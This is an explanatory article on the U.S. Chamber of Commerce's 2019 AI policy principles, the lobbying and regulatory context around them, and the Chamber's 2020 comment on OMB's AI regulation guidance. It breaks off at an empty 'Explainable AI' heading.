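# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2019 Principles on Artificial Intelligence

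## Who wrote the 2019 principles, and why then?

On 23 September 2019 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business federation in the United States, published ten principles on how governments should use, support and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, issued them jointly with the Chamber's Center for Global Regulatory Cooperation, which deals with regulation abroad. The principles are non-binding and total fewer than a thousand words. The Chamber urged governments to rely on existing law, to match any new rules to the risk of each use of AI, and to support the technology with research money, public data and training.

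### The Chamber and its two units

The Chamber is a private association, founded in 1912, that lobbies on behalf of business. Despite its name, it is not part of the government. In a 2018 press release, *U.S. Chamber Releases Privacy Principles*, it said it represented the interests of more than 3 million businesses, along with state and local chambers and industry associations. Far fewer businesses take part in writing any one position. Nearly 200 companies and trade associations helped write the privacy principles, and more than 50 companies helped write the AI principles.

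Members help define the Chamber's policy on issues that matter to them through committees, according to its page *Policy Committees, Councils and Task Forces*. The Chamber then presses those positions on officials, and says it works to improve or eliminate rules it finds outdated or overreaching "in the agencies, in Congress, or in the courts." It spent $76.38 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a tracker of political spending cited in Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*. In June 2026 it announced a $100 million gift from an anonymous donor for advocacy in the states, in Washington and in the courts, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Reveals $100 Million to Boost Policy, Courts Agenda* (2026). Money is a poor measure of results, though. In *US Chamber Is Trying to Get Its Mojo Back* (2025), Bloomberg Government judged the Chamber's influence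 on policy smaller than it had been ten or twenty years earlier.

C_TEC connects the Chamber with technology companies. Williams (2015), in *U.S. Chamber's tech outreach effort finds new advocate*, described an earlier Chamber outreach program to an industry that had "not always seen eye-to-eye" with the group. On its page *Our Mission*, the Chamber lists C_TEC working groups on topics including AI, automated vehicles and data privacy. The Chamber also advertises that C_TEC hosts commissioners from the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, and that member companies can hold "off the record" meetings with them. C_TEC sometimes drafts model legislation and explains the principles behind it to lawmakers and their staff.

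The second unit is the *Center for Global Regulatory Cooperation*, whose page describes the Chamber's campaigns against foreign rules it regards as protectionist, such as requirements to store data inside a country's borders. Members who join help set the center's priorities. AmCham Latvia, the American chamber of commerce in that country, shared the AI principles with its readers as "a starting point for the Chamber's international AI practice," which the center would run within a program called Project Data Driven Innovation.

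Each unit addressed one of the two audiences that the Chamber named in its release. Tim Day, the senior vice president who led C_TEC, offered the principles as a guide for federal, state and local policymakers in the United States. Sean Heather, senior vice president for international regulatory affairs, encouraged "foreign capitals" to use them for guidance. This helps explain why the short document contains both a warning about state and local AI laws and a demand that governments let data cross borders.

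### Two earlier sets of principles

By September 2019 the Chamber had already issued two other sets of principles in little more than a year, the first on consumer privacy. Day had promised a House subcommittee in May 2018 that the Chamber would write privacy principles. When he delivered ten of them that September, Day (2018) attributed them to consumer concerns, a privacy initiative in California and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He was more candid with a reporter, acknowledging in Axios' *Businesses push for national privacy rules* (2018) that the proposal was a defensive move, since California had passed a law and the Chamber worried that other states would copy it. Williams (2018), in *Business groups release internet privacy principles*, noted that the Internet Association, a trade group, had also released its own set ahead of the same Senate hearing.

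The central request in the privacy text was preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. The Chamber had been interested in preemption for twenty years when it turned to AI. It had filed a brief in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car-safety case, arguing that courts deciding one lawsuit at a time are badly placed to set nationwide standards. *Federal Preemption* (2023), by the Congressional Research Service, cites the case, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal regulatory scheme blocked certain lawsuits under state common law even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them.

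Supporters of preemption value uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents want room for states to experiment, and they think state governments answer more directly to citizens. Laura Moy of Georgetown University objected to preemption on practical grounds, telling Axios that states can act quickly and Washington cannot. Industries had asked for years for one national rule on notifying consumers of data breaches, but Congress had not agreed on one. By Moy's count, eight states had passed breach legislation in 2018 alone. In the AI principles, the Chamber repeated its complaint about a "patchwork" of differing state and local laws that apply to the same business, but it did not ask Congress for preemption.

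Two more ideas in the AI text had already appeared in the privacy debate. One is risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of a technology that could do more harm. Software that helps diagnose cancer, for example, would face closer scrutiny than software that sorts holiday photographs. The Chamber's privacy principles applied the idea to data, with tighter controls for more sensitive information. More contentiously, they also confined enforcement to cases of "concrete harm to individuals." As Axios pointed out, a regulator who must wait for definite or imminent harm has less power to make companies prevent a breach.

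The other is sector-specific oversight, in which each industry's regulators supervise AI under that industry's laws and no single AI law covers everyone. American privacy law already worked roughly this way in 2018, with one standard for health care and another for retail. The Chamber wanted one set of privacy rules for all industries that year, but in 2019 it wanted governments to consider keeping the sector-specific approach for AI. These positions can be reconciled if its main concern was how many separate sets of rules a company must follow. States were adding sets of privacy rules, and a single federal law would have reduced their number, whereas a general AI law would have added one more. The texts also fit a less charitable reading, that the Chamber preferred whichever arrangement promised to burden business less.

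C_TEC soon turned its privacy principles into a model bill, which it wrote with member companies and gave to Congress in February 2019, about five months after publishing the principles. On 2 August 2019, the Chamber published five principles for self-driving vehicles. In *AV Policy Principles* (2019), it called for a clear division of responsibilities between federal, state and local regulators, and for an industry-led approach to testing.

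### What is known about the drafting

On 26 July 2019, two months before the AI principles appeared, C_TEC announced an AI Working Group to educate lawmakers and the public about AI and to advocate for policies "that enable it to flourish." The co-chairs were Addie Cooke of Accenture, a consulting firm, and Pamela Walker of Splunk, which sells software for analyzing machine data. The vice-chairs were Lisa Fletcher of Clarifai, a smaller AI company, and Mark O'Riley of IBM (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2019).

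This group may well have written the principles, but the Chamber did not say so in July or September. It wrote only that it had worked on the AI text "in collaboration with more than 50" member companies of all sizes and sectors. By contrast, it expressly credited the vehicle principles to its Autonomous Vehicle Working Group, a body of 65 companies and trade associations.

The Chamber has not published the names of those companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim about sizes and sectors. The four companies whose names are public all sell technology or advice about it. Banks, hospitals, retailers and manufacturers, which mostly buy AI, may have been well represented among the 50, but none were in the working group's announced leadership. In the foreword to a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), David Hirschmann, then C_TEC's president, presented the privacy and AI principles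 as products of industry consensus (the printed word is "census"). The Chamber has not said who drafted the AI principles, which points the members disputed or how they reached agreement.

### The policy moment of 2019

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, which set up a federal AI strategy called the American AI Initiative. Most of it concerned research, data and training. The important part for business lobbyists was section 6, which set two tasks with a deadline of 180 days. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had to publish a draft memorandum on how to approach regulating AI for public comment before sending the final version to all agencies. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have another 180 days to submit plans consistent with it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department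 of Commerce, had to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for AI.

Much of the lobbying in the following months concerned voluntary consensus standards, which are technical or management standards that industry and other parties agree on but no one is legally bound to follow. In C_TEC's comments to NIST, Day (2019) mentioned a possible standard for assuring the safety of automated driving systems. A carmaker could adopt it to reassure customers or insurers without any law requiring it. Federal policy already favored such standards, under a statute and the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119*. NIST explained in *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the plan it submitted on 9 August, that agencies contribute expertise to these standards and may later write them into regulations or purchasing contracts. Shaping a standard early may therefore also shape a later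 rule.

*Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (NIST, 2019) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as IBM and Accenture, two of the companies that would soon help lead the Chamber's working group. The Chamber is absent from that first round of comments. The Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, wrote to NIST on 10 June that government should collaborate with the private sector, respect the differences between industries and avoid setting standards too early for a young technology. Most of these ideas also appear in the Chamber's principles, which came out more than three months later. Similar ideas in later government documents therefore do not by themselves show that officials took them from the Chamber.

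C_TEC joined in the second round, with comments dated 19 July on NIST's draft plan. Day praised the draft for relying on voluntary standards driven by the private sector, and asked agencies to consider existing rules before working on new standards for particular industries. Day also wanted standards on ethical and social questions to be voluntary and led by groups outside the federal government. C_TEC announced the working group a week later, so the group inherited at least part of its position. One passage in the letter, on the need for international "rules of the road," matches a sentence in NIST's final plan almost word for word. The letter may have influenced the plan, or Day may have been repeating NIST's draft.

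The main event abroad came in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. All 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation, which is not legally binding, has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments.

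Day had welcomed the OECD text in July as a basis for a "responsible, but measured" response by governments. The Chamber formally endorsed it in the September release, where it stressed American leadership in the drafting and called the result a flexible standard. The endorsement had some drawback for a business group, because the OECD expected organizations that deploy AI to give people harmed by a system enough plain information to challenge the outcome. The Chamber addressed its own text to governments and mentioned transparency and accountability as values, without spelling out what a company owes to anyone. The OECD also differed in its process. It drew on more than 50 experts, about as many as the Chamber, but included people from trade unions and civil society and published the experts' names. The Chamber endorsed the 2019 wording, which the OECD revised in 2023 and 2024.

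No available document gives the Chamber's reasons for publishing in September, but the federal timetable may help explain the timing. The 180-day deadline fell on 10 August. NIST met it with a day to spare, but the budget office missed it and did not release its draft guidance until early 2020. The Chamber thus released its principles about six weeks after the memorandum was due, before officials had shown the public a draft. Lawyers in Washington saw the release as lobbying on policy that was still being made. The law firm Akin Gump titled its 1 October alert *U.S. Chamber's AI Principles Latest Industry Effort to Push Policy* (2019). In the firm's longer account, Barone and colleagues placed the principles among several attempts by private groups to be heard while Congress and the administration worked on AI.

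## What do the principles ask governments to do?

Each of the ten principles has a heading phrased as an instruction and a paragraph explaining it. In the order in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published them, governments should:

1. recognize that trustworthy AI is a partnership;
2. be mindful of existing rules and regulations;
3. adopt risk-based approaches to AI governance;
4. support private and public investment in AI research and development;
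5. build an AI-ready workforce;
6. promote open and accessible government data;
7. pursue robust and flexible privacy regimes;
8. advance intellectual property frameworks that protect and promote innovation;
9. commit to cross-border data flows;
10. abide by international standards.

Four of the ten principles, on partnership, existing rules, risk and standards, are about how governments should govern AI. The other six are mostly about what AI developers want from governments, such as research money, trained workers, data and protection for their code.

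### Partnership, existing law and standards

The Chamber begins by naming transparency, explainability, fairness and accountability as values of trustworthy AI, without defining them. It argues that technology changes too fast for governments to secure these values alone, and asks that any governance framework be flexible and come from a "transparent, voluntary, and multi-stakeholder process." Here "voluntary" describes the process. Companies and civil-society groups could join it freely and the result could still be a binding rule, so the Chamber does not rule out legislation, though it plainly leans toward softer arrangements.

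The principle on existing rules begins by noting that AI "does not exist in a legal vacuum." For example, the laws on when a bank may refuse a loan apply whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Where new concerns arise, governments "should consider maintaining a sector-specific approach." Hunton's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Releases Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a law-firm summary, strengthens this to "should adopt." In the same sentence of the principles, the Chamber also asks governments to remove or modify regulations that impede AI. It doesn't say how to tell a barrier from a protection, and many rules are both. A requirement that a doctor approve every diagnosis, for instance, slows down diagnostic software but also lets doctors catch its mistakes.

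There is a respectable economic case for starting with existing law. In regulatory comments, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argues that nobody yet knows all the uses of AI, so rules written for the technology itself tend to prohibit some beneficial uses while missing some harms. Small firms also struggle most with the fixed costs of compliance. Existing law often includes a right to sue as well, an advantage the Chamber did not mention. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that risk regulation usually tries to prevent harm and does little to compensate people when prevention fails. It also deprives regulators of the lessons they can draw from lawsuits.

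Under the heading "Abide by International Standards," the Chamber asks governments only to support industry-led standards in recognized international bodies and to use them "on a voluntary basis wherever possible," which is a weaker request than the heading suggests. A company selling in thirty countries would gain a single set of technical expectations. Companies that can spare staff for standards committees would also gain a large part in writing the standards.

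### The two tests in the risk principle

On risk, the Chamber asks for flexible approaches "based on use cases, rather than prescriptive requirements." A high-risk use should get more scrutiny than one where the risk of "concrete harms to individuals" is low. The Chamber also discusses "industry led, voluntary accountability mechanisms," which might include a company's own audits or an industry code. These mechanisms should account for the different roles that companies play and focus on concrete harms to individuals that "can be empirically linked" to the use of AI.

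The Chamber's principles call for an empirical link for voluntary mechanisms, but they do not require governments to prove harm before regulating. For regulation, the Chamber wrote that a rule should be precise and aimed only at the uses that call for it, and that governments should weigh it against the "economic and social benefits forfeited by its enactment." Read literally, the principles set a stricter evidence requirement for voluntary mechanisms than for regulation. The Chamber has not explained this difference, which may be a drafting accident.

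The test for regulation is also tilted against new rules, because the Chamber spells out the benefits a rule would block but not the harms it would prevent. The phrase "to individuals" also fits some harms badly. If AI-written falsehoods slightly lowered everyone's trust in an election, it would be hard to name one person who had suffered a concrete harm.

### Research, workers, data and code

The Chamber asks governments to partner with leading businesses on research, fund both basic research and work on trustworthy AI, and provide testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. It asks for joint programs to train workers and for steps to attract and keep talent from abroad. The Chamber also wants governments to release their own data in structured, machine-readable formats, with suitable privacy and security protections, and to fund improvements in its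 quality.

In its privacy principle, the Chamber asks for rules that let companies collect, keep and process data for AI while preserving consumers' rights. It also refers policymakers to its 2018 privacy principles, which call for preemption and for enforcement only in cases of concrete harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Roadmap for Federal Policymakers Offered After U.S. Chamber Led Industry-Wide Discussion* also calls for denying consumers any right to sue under a federal privacy law.

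The principles use their firmest language on intellectual property. Governments "must not require companies to transfer or provide access to" source code, algorithms, data sets or other AI-related intellectual property. The Government of Canada's text of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a trade agreement Americans call the USMCA, has a narrower ban. Under it, a government may not demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, from another member country's company as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. A regulator or court may still obtain the code for a specific investigation, with safeguards against leaks. The Chamber's principle has no such exception and also covers data sets.

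*USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defends the trade agreement's ban as protection against forced disclosure. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) objects even to this milder version and warns of "disastrous effects" on the regulation of technology companies.

The Chamber also asks governments to "steadfastly commit" to keeping data moving across borders, and it treats requirements to store data locally as barriers to trade. The trade agreement lets a country restrict data transfers when this is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, but the Chamber mentions no such exception.

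### An order of questions for a regulator

The Chamber did not lay out a procedure. A regulator who wanted to follow the principles could still assemble one from them:

1. Does existing law already apply to this use of AI?
2. If so, does it leave a gap?
3. How risky is the use?
4. Would a voluntary measure deal with the problem?
5. If not, is the proposed rule narrow, and is it worth the benefits it would forfeit?

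This sequence of questions is a reconstruction. The early questions have some support from a later statement, in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told a federal agency that it favored "risk-based models and gap filling of existing laws and regulations." The fourth question has the least support, because the Chamber never wrote that governments must try voluntary measures before legislating. The principles also don't contain the phrase "avoid premature regulation," though it fairly summarizes the whole approach.

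Federal law already forbids employers to discriminate by race, age or disability. It is less clear whether the law also covers a company that sells employers a program that scores job applicants and rejects those with low scores. A federal court in California has been considering that question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleged that screening tools made by Workday, a software company, had discriminated on all three grounds. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward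 as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

So far the case supports the Chamber's premise, because laws much older than the software have applied to it without any AI statute. Those laws may still leave a gap. Under the legal standard of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination statute does not give job applicants this protection. HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts had agreed with Workday's view, while the California court had taken the opposite view in 2017. The protection matters a great deal for software because a rejected applicant can rarely show that anyone meant the program to disfavor older people.

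Hiring tools pose a high risk by the Chamber's own measure, since losing a job opportunity is a concrete harm to an individual. A vendor could voluntarily compare its tool's rejection rates by age and publish the results. If too few vendors did so, a regulator could require the comparison for hiring tools alone. That rule would be specific and narrow. The regulator would still have to weigh fairer hiring against slower hiring and higher costs for small vendors, and the Chamber gives no guidance on how to do this.

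The regulator might also want to inspect the algorithm and its training data, but the intellectual property principle forbids governments to demand access to them. An auditor can partly get around this by submitting matched applications that differ only in age and comparing the scores.

For a program that sorts invoices, the first question is nearly enough to decide the matter, because contract and accounting law already deal with late or missing payments and the usual harm is a late fee. If the company starts using the same program to label suppliers as likely fraudsters and cut them off, the risk rises sharply even though the code is unchanged. A regulator who looks at how the program is used will notice that increase.

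### Who judges the risk?

The Chamber does not specify who should decide that hiring is high-risk and invoices are not. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) uses Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's list of five tasks that any risk-based regulator must carry out: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and link those categories to institutions and resources. The Chamber identified individuals as the people at risk and left the other four tasks open.

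Defenders of the principles can answer that a sector-specific approach already implies who decides. Medical regulators would judge medical software, and financial regulators would judge lending software. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, not even the European Union's much longer AI Act, which sorts systems into four tiers and puts employment among the high-risk areas. The paper also cites criticism that the Act's categories are inflexible and that companies largely certify themselves.

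This is a good defense of the Chamber's brevity, but it still matters who judges. Kaminski describes how American regulators were unsure what animal studies of cancer-causing substances in food implied for humans, and settled on a factor of one hundred to convert the results. The number looked scientific, but choosing it meant deciding how much danger to accept. Deciding whether a hiring tool is "fair" will involve the same kind of choice, and voters will find that choice hard to see if experts or companies present it as technical.

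Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry," and argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. The Chamber's partnership would give companies a larger role in writing standards and codes, although regulators do need their technical knowledge. A new central AI agency would not easily avoid the problem, since the same companies would lobby it too.

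### Do voluntary measures work?

The best evidence comes from a study of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

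These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But the White House had created no way to monitor compliance, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed little was being discreet or negligent. Kolt (2024) adds an economic reason for doubt, which is that the organizations that build AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms it causes.

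Voluntary measures have advantages. Companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across several legal systems. Wang, Huang and colleagues also found that some commitments suited some companies poorly, such as extra security for model weights at firms that mostly do not develop models. This supports the Chamber's request that accountability mechanisms recognize companies' different roles. The researchers also recommended precise promises and public evidence of compliance, but the Chamber did not ask companies for such evidence. Its stronger reply is that existing law still applies when companies adopt a voluntary code, though this helps only where existing law covers the harm.

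### Harms that have not happened yet

Suppose a general-purpose AI model could help someone with little training build a biological weapon, and nobody has yet done so. Existing law bans the weapon and controls many of the materials. The law is much less clear about the duties of the company that made the model, since courts rarely hold the maker of a general tool responsible for a crime it could not foresee. A regulator could reasonably conclude that existing law leaves a gap there.

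The Chamber does not say how to rate a harm that is extremely severe but of unknown probability. Mass death is a concrete harm to individuals, and "risk" can include events that have not occurred. But the Chamber says a voluntary safety code should focus on harms that "can be empirically linked" to AI, and no one has yet been harmed in this way. A laboratory test showing that the model helps novices might count as evidence of a link, or perhaps only an attack would. Regulation needs no such link, but the regulator would have to weigh definite lost benefits against a danger that nobody can quantify.

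Several scholars think this difficulty is inherent in risk regulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the approach assumes people can list the risks in advance and that causes and effects stay stable enough to predict. The paper accepts these assumptions for fairly closed systems, which might include the invoice sorter. Fry argues that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome.

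*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a clean safety record can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. The paper also describes how the tobacco industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. But some people ask for strong evidence in good faith. The paper quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk mean little because there is no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a strict rule could give up real medical or economic benefits on the basis of a guess.

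Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it strengthens the case for process rules, such as registering powerful models or reporting accidents, because these cost little and produce the missing evidence. The Chamber did not make this distinction. A reporting duty could be specific and cheap and still fail the Chamber's test, because a duty attached to a model is not "tailored to appropriate use cases."

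### General-purpose models

This last problem extends well beyond weapons. When the Chamber wrote its principles in 2019, regulators mostly dealt with programs built for one task, such as scoring loans. A single model can now draft contracts, write children's stories and screen job applicants. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues for regulating AI as a technology as well as in particular applications. Otherwise each regulator may oversee AI only in its own industry, while nobody oversees the model that all those industries use.

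*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) supports the Chamber's focus on uses, though it does not appear to draw on the Chamber's work. It argues that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because it has so many uses. Using one to write a children's story raises questions about suitable content, while using it to draft a contract raises questions about confidentiality and invented citations. A rule for the whole model must ignore these differences and rely on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Such a rule may cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads falsehoods but took little computing power to train.

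Companies can also get around a technical definition by using methods it doesn't cover. When European law restricted crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues allow exceptions to this defense. They would accept rules based on a model's technical features if regulating uses is impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They discuss biological weapons as a possible case, but note that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, which governments can control directly. The Chamber would recognize the weighing of costs and benefits, but it made no exception where regulating uses will not work.

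*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the companies that build the most capable models, including their internal research and safety practices. Companies change more slowly than their models, so such a rule should stay relevant longer. It would still be hard to reconcile with the Chamber's test, because it would apply to a few firms regardless of how customers used their models.

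## How did the Chamber use the principles in 2020 and 2021?

In January 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released its overdue draft guidance on regulating AI. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) set a deadline of 13 March, and that day the Chamber filed a comment that cited the 2019 principles. In October 2020 the Chamber sent NIST a filing on explainable AI that contains many of the same ideas but does not cite the principles. It cited them again in a filing to NIST in September 2021.

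### The comment to OMB

The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), was a memorandum from Russell Vought, OMB's acting director, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It covered AI that companies develop and use, but not the government's own AI. Vought told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation, to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to match their response to the degree of risk.

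Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, strongly endorsed the draft's approach in his comment, saying it "shares a similar perspective to" the Chamber's principles (Bradley, 2020). The comment cites the principles only in that sentence. (The footnote dates both the principles and the OECD's 2019 Recommendation March 2020, which is probably when someone looked them up.) Many of Bradley's requests read like specific versions of the principles, and a few reuse their wording. For example, he asked that agencies not require access to companies' "source code, algorithms, and data sets."

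Bradley also stated an order of steps that the principles had only implied. An agency should first ask whether it needs to do anything specific to AI, then whether a non-regulatory measure would be enough, and only then start writing a rule. Under this approach, agencies would consider voluntary measures first but would not have to try them and wait for the results.

Bradley went further on state law than the principles, which had not asked for preemption of AI laws. Bradley supported Vought's suggestion that agencies use their authority against burdensome and inconsistent state laws, and thought preemption might be inappropriate only in some industries that states already regulate thoroughly. Bradley named no such industry, but insurance would be an obvious example. An OMB memorandum cannot override a state law, so an agency would still need authority from Congress. Elsewhere in the comment,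 Bradley wanted new approaches to fairness to leave established definitions alone, "including state laws."

Bradley also asked for independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, to follow the draft so that businesses would face one approach across the government. Congress set up these agencies to have some independence from the White House, and Bradley read the draft as not covering them. NAFCU, a trade group for credit unions, was less keen on uniformity. It thought its own regulator should consider the memorandum but encouraged the regulator "to chart its own path."

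Bradley's account of risk was more specific and broader than the Chamber's in 2019, which dealt mainly with concrete harms to individuals. The comment lists safety and human life, critical infrastructure, financial market stability and concrete harm to individuals as factors to consider. If trading programs caused a market crash, a regulator using the 2020 list could count the crash as a harm without tracing losses to particular people. Bradley also wanted OMB to issue guidelines defining risk, so that two agencies would not rate the same kind of system very differently.

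The Chamber also wanted agencies to compare an AI system with the human process it replaces. Google (2020) made the same argument, using the example of drones that inspect wind turbines hundreds of feet up. A drone may miss a crack, but sending a person up the tower is dangerous. The comparison is sensible, and Vought's draft already required it, so the Chamber was supporting OMB's text here. Vought had also asked agencies to check whether AI changes the type of error, but Bradley did not address this. If a bank replaces loan officers, whose mistakes vary, with one faulty program, it may repeat the same mistake at every branch.

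### Disparate impact

Bradley cautioned against any agency action that "extends a disparate impact standard" to judge fairness, and gave no reason. The American Bankers Association, commenting on the same draft, explained how the standard works in mortgage lending. Suppose a lender's software favors applicants who have lived at one address for a long time. The rule is the same for everyone, but it may lead the lender to reject far more applicants of one race. Under the Fair Housing Act, the lender can be liable for this without proof that it meant to discriminate. The lender can defend the rule by showing that it is necessary for a legitimate business objective, such as predicting defaults, but still loses if a less discriminatory rule would meet that objective.

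The standard applies more clearly under some laws than others. According to the bankers, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not expressly include it, though regulators routinely assert that it applies. Bradley may therefore have been asking agencies only to avoid applying the standard under laws that lack it. The sentence could also mean that agencies should not apply it to AI at all.

The bankers complained that a model may use huge amounts of data in which many attributes are bundled together, and that the vendor may refuse to test how well the model works without some of them. They said small banks rarely have the experts to run such tests themselves. Even so, the association asked regulators for clear and consistent guidance on how to comply, which is a different request from the Chamber's.

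The same complexity is also an argument for the disparate impact standard, because a program's developers may not know which data act as proxies for race. Bradley asked agencies to focus on harms that could be "empirically linked to discrimination." In 2019 the Chamber had used "empirically linked" for voluntary accountability mechanisms, and it now applied a similar test to what agencies should do. A large gap in rejection rates is an empirical finding, but it may have no legal consequence without the disparate impact standard.

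The dispute was already under way in housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had proposed defenses for lenders that use algorithms, and the bankers supported the proposal. A December 2020 Brookings commentary, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, argued that the department's final rule would make it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them. A federal court had blocked that rule in October.

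### What OMB changed

Vought issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020. Comparing it with the draft shows which of the Chamber's requests match changes in the text.

| The Chamber's request | Draft, January 2020 | Final, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in independent agencies | No mention of them in its scope | Expressly includes them |
| Make agencies "articulate a clear public policy need" | Asks for a clear explanation of the need | Uses the Chamber's phrase |
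| Keep any rules technology-neutral | Asks for flexible, performance-based approaches | Adds "technology neutral" |
| Replace "guarantee" in the security passage | "guaranteeing systemic resilience" | "providing systemic resilience" |
| Define when a national standard is "essential" | No definition | No definition |
| Define "sufficient" quality for training data | Calls for sufficient quality | Omits the sentence |
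| Rethink the warning about anticompetitive effects | Warns that AI could favor incumbents | Keeps the warning word for word |
| Have agencies submit plans by the end of 2020 | Due 180 days after the final memorandum | Due 17 May 2021 |
| Avoid extending disparate impact | No mention | No mention |

The phrase "clear public policy need" is the best evidence that someone at OMB used the Chamber's comment. It appears in the comment but not in the draft guidance, and Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), the final version, uses it in both the main text and the appendix on rulemaking. A second match is in the passage on transparency, where Vought added a distinction similar to Bradley's between what a layperson needs to understand about an algorithm and what a technical expert needs.

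The other matches are weaker evidence, because other groups wanted the same things. The Business Roundtable filed on the same day as the Chamber and also wrote, in nearly the same words, that no one can guarantee a system's security against cyber threats. CCIA (2020), a trade association for computer and communications companies, had asked for technology-neutral rules a day earlier. OMB may have taken these edits from one commenter, from several, or from its own lawyers.

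Vought did not credit any commenter, but OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) set out its responses to public comments on a different memorandum, about the government's own use of AI.

OMB moved away from the Chamber's position on competition. Bradley had argued that AI could just as well increase competition, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should consider the matter. Vought kept the disputed sentence and added another, telling agencies that rely on private-sector work to make sure they do not entrench established companies or raise barriers to newcomers. The addition addresses the risk that large companies will write industry-led standards to suit themselves.

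Even if OMB adopted a few of the Chamber's phrases, that would not show that the 2019 principles shaped the guidance as a whole. President Trump ordered the guidance seven months before the Chamber published its principles. Vought also relied throughout on Executive Order 12866, which has required agencies since 1993 to weigh costs and benefits and to consider the degree of risk. The Chamber has long supported that order, so it and OMB could have reached a "similar perspective" separately. OMB's staff may have read the principles before finishing the draft, but no public document shows that they did.

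Another commenter, the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2020), asked OMB to cover the government's own AI, prohibit secret profiling and require transparency in automated decisions about people. The final memorandum still excluded government AI and did not prohibit secret profiling.

Like the Chamber, Brookings favored the sector-specific and risk-based approach, but it objected that the memorandum treated its principles as a checklist for agencies to complete before they could write any rule. Brookings argued that regulators already needed new rules or tougher enforcement for medical devices, hiring tools and self-driving vehicles. Vought did allow for rules that "address specific and identifiable risks," so the memorandum's practical effect depended on how much proof OMB's reviewers would demand that a rule was needed.

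### Explainable AI

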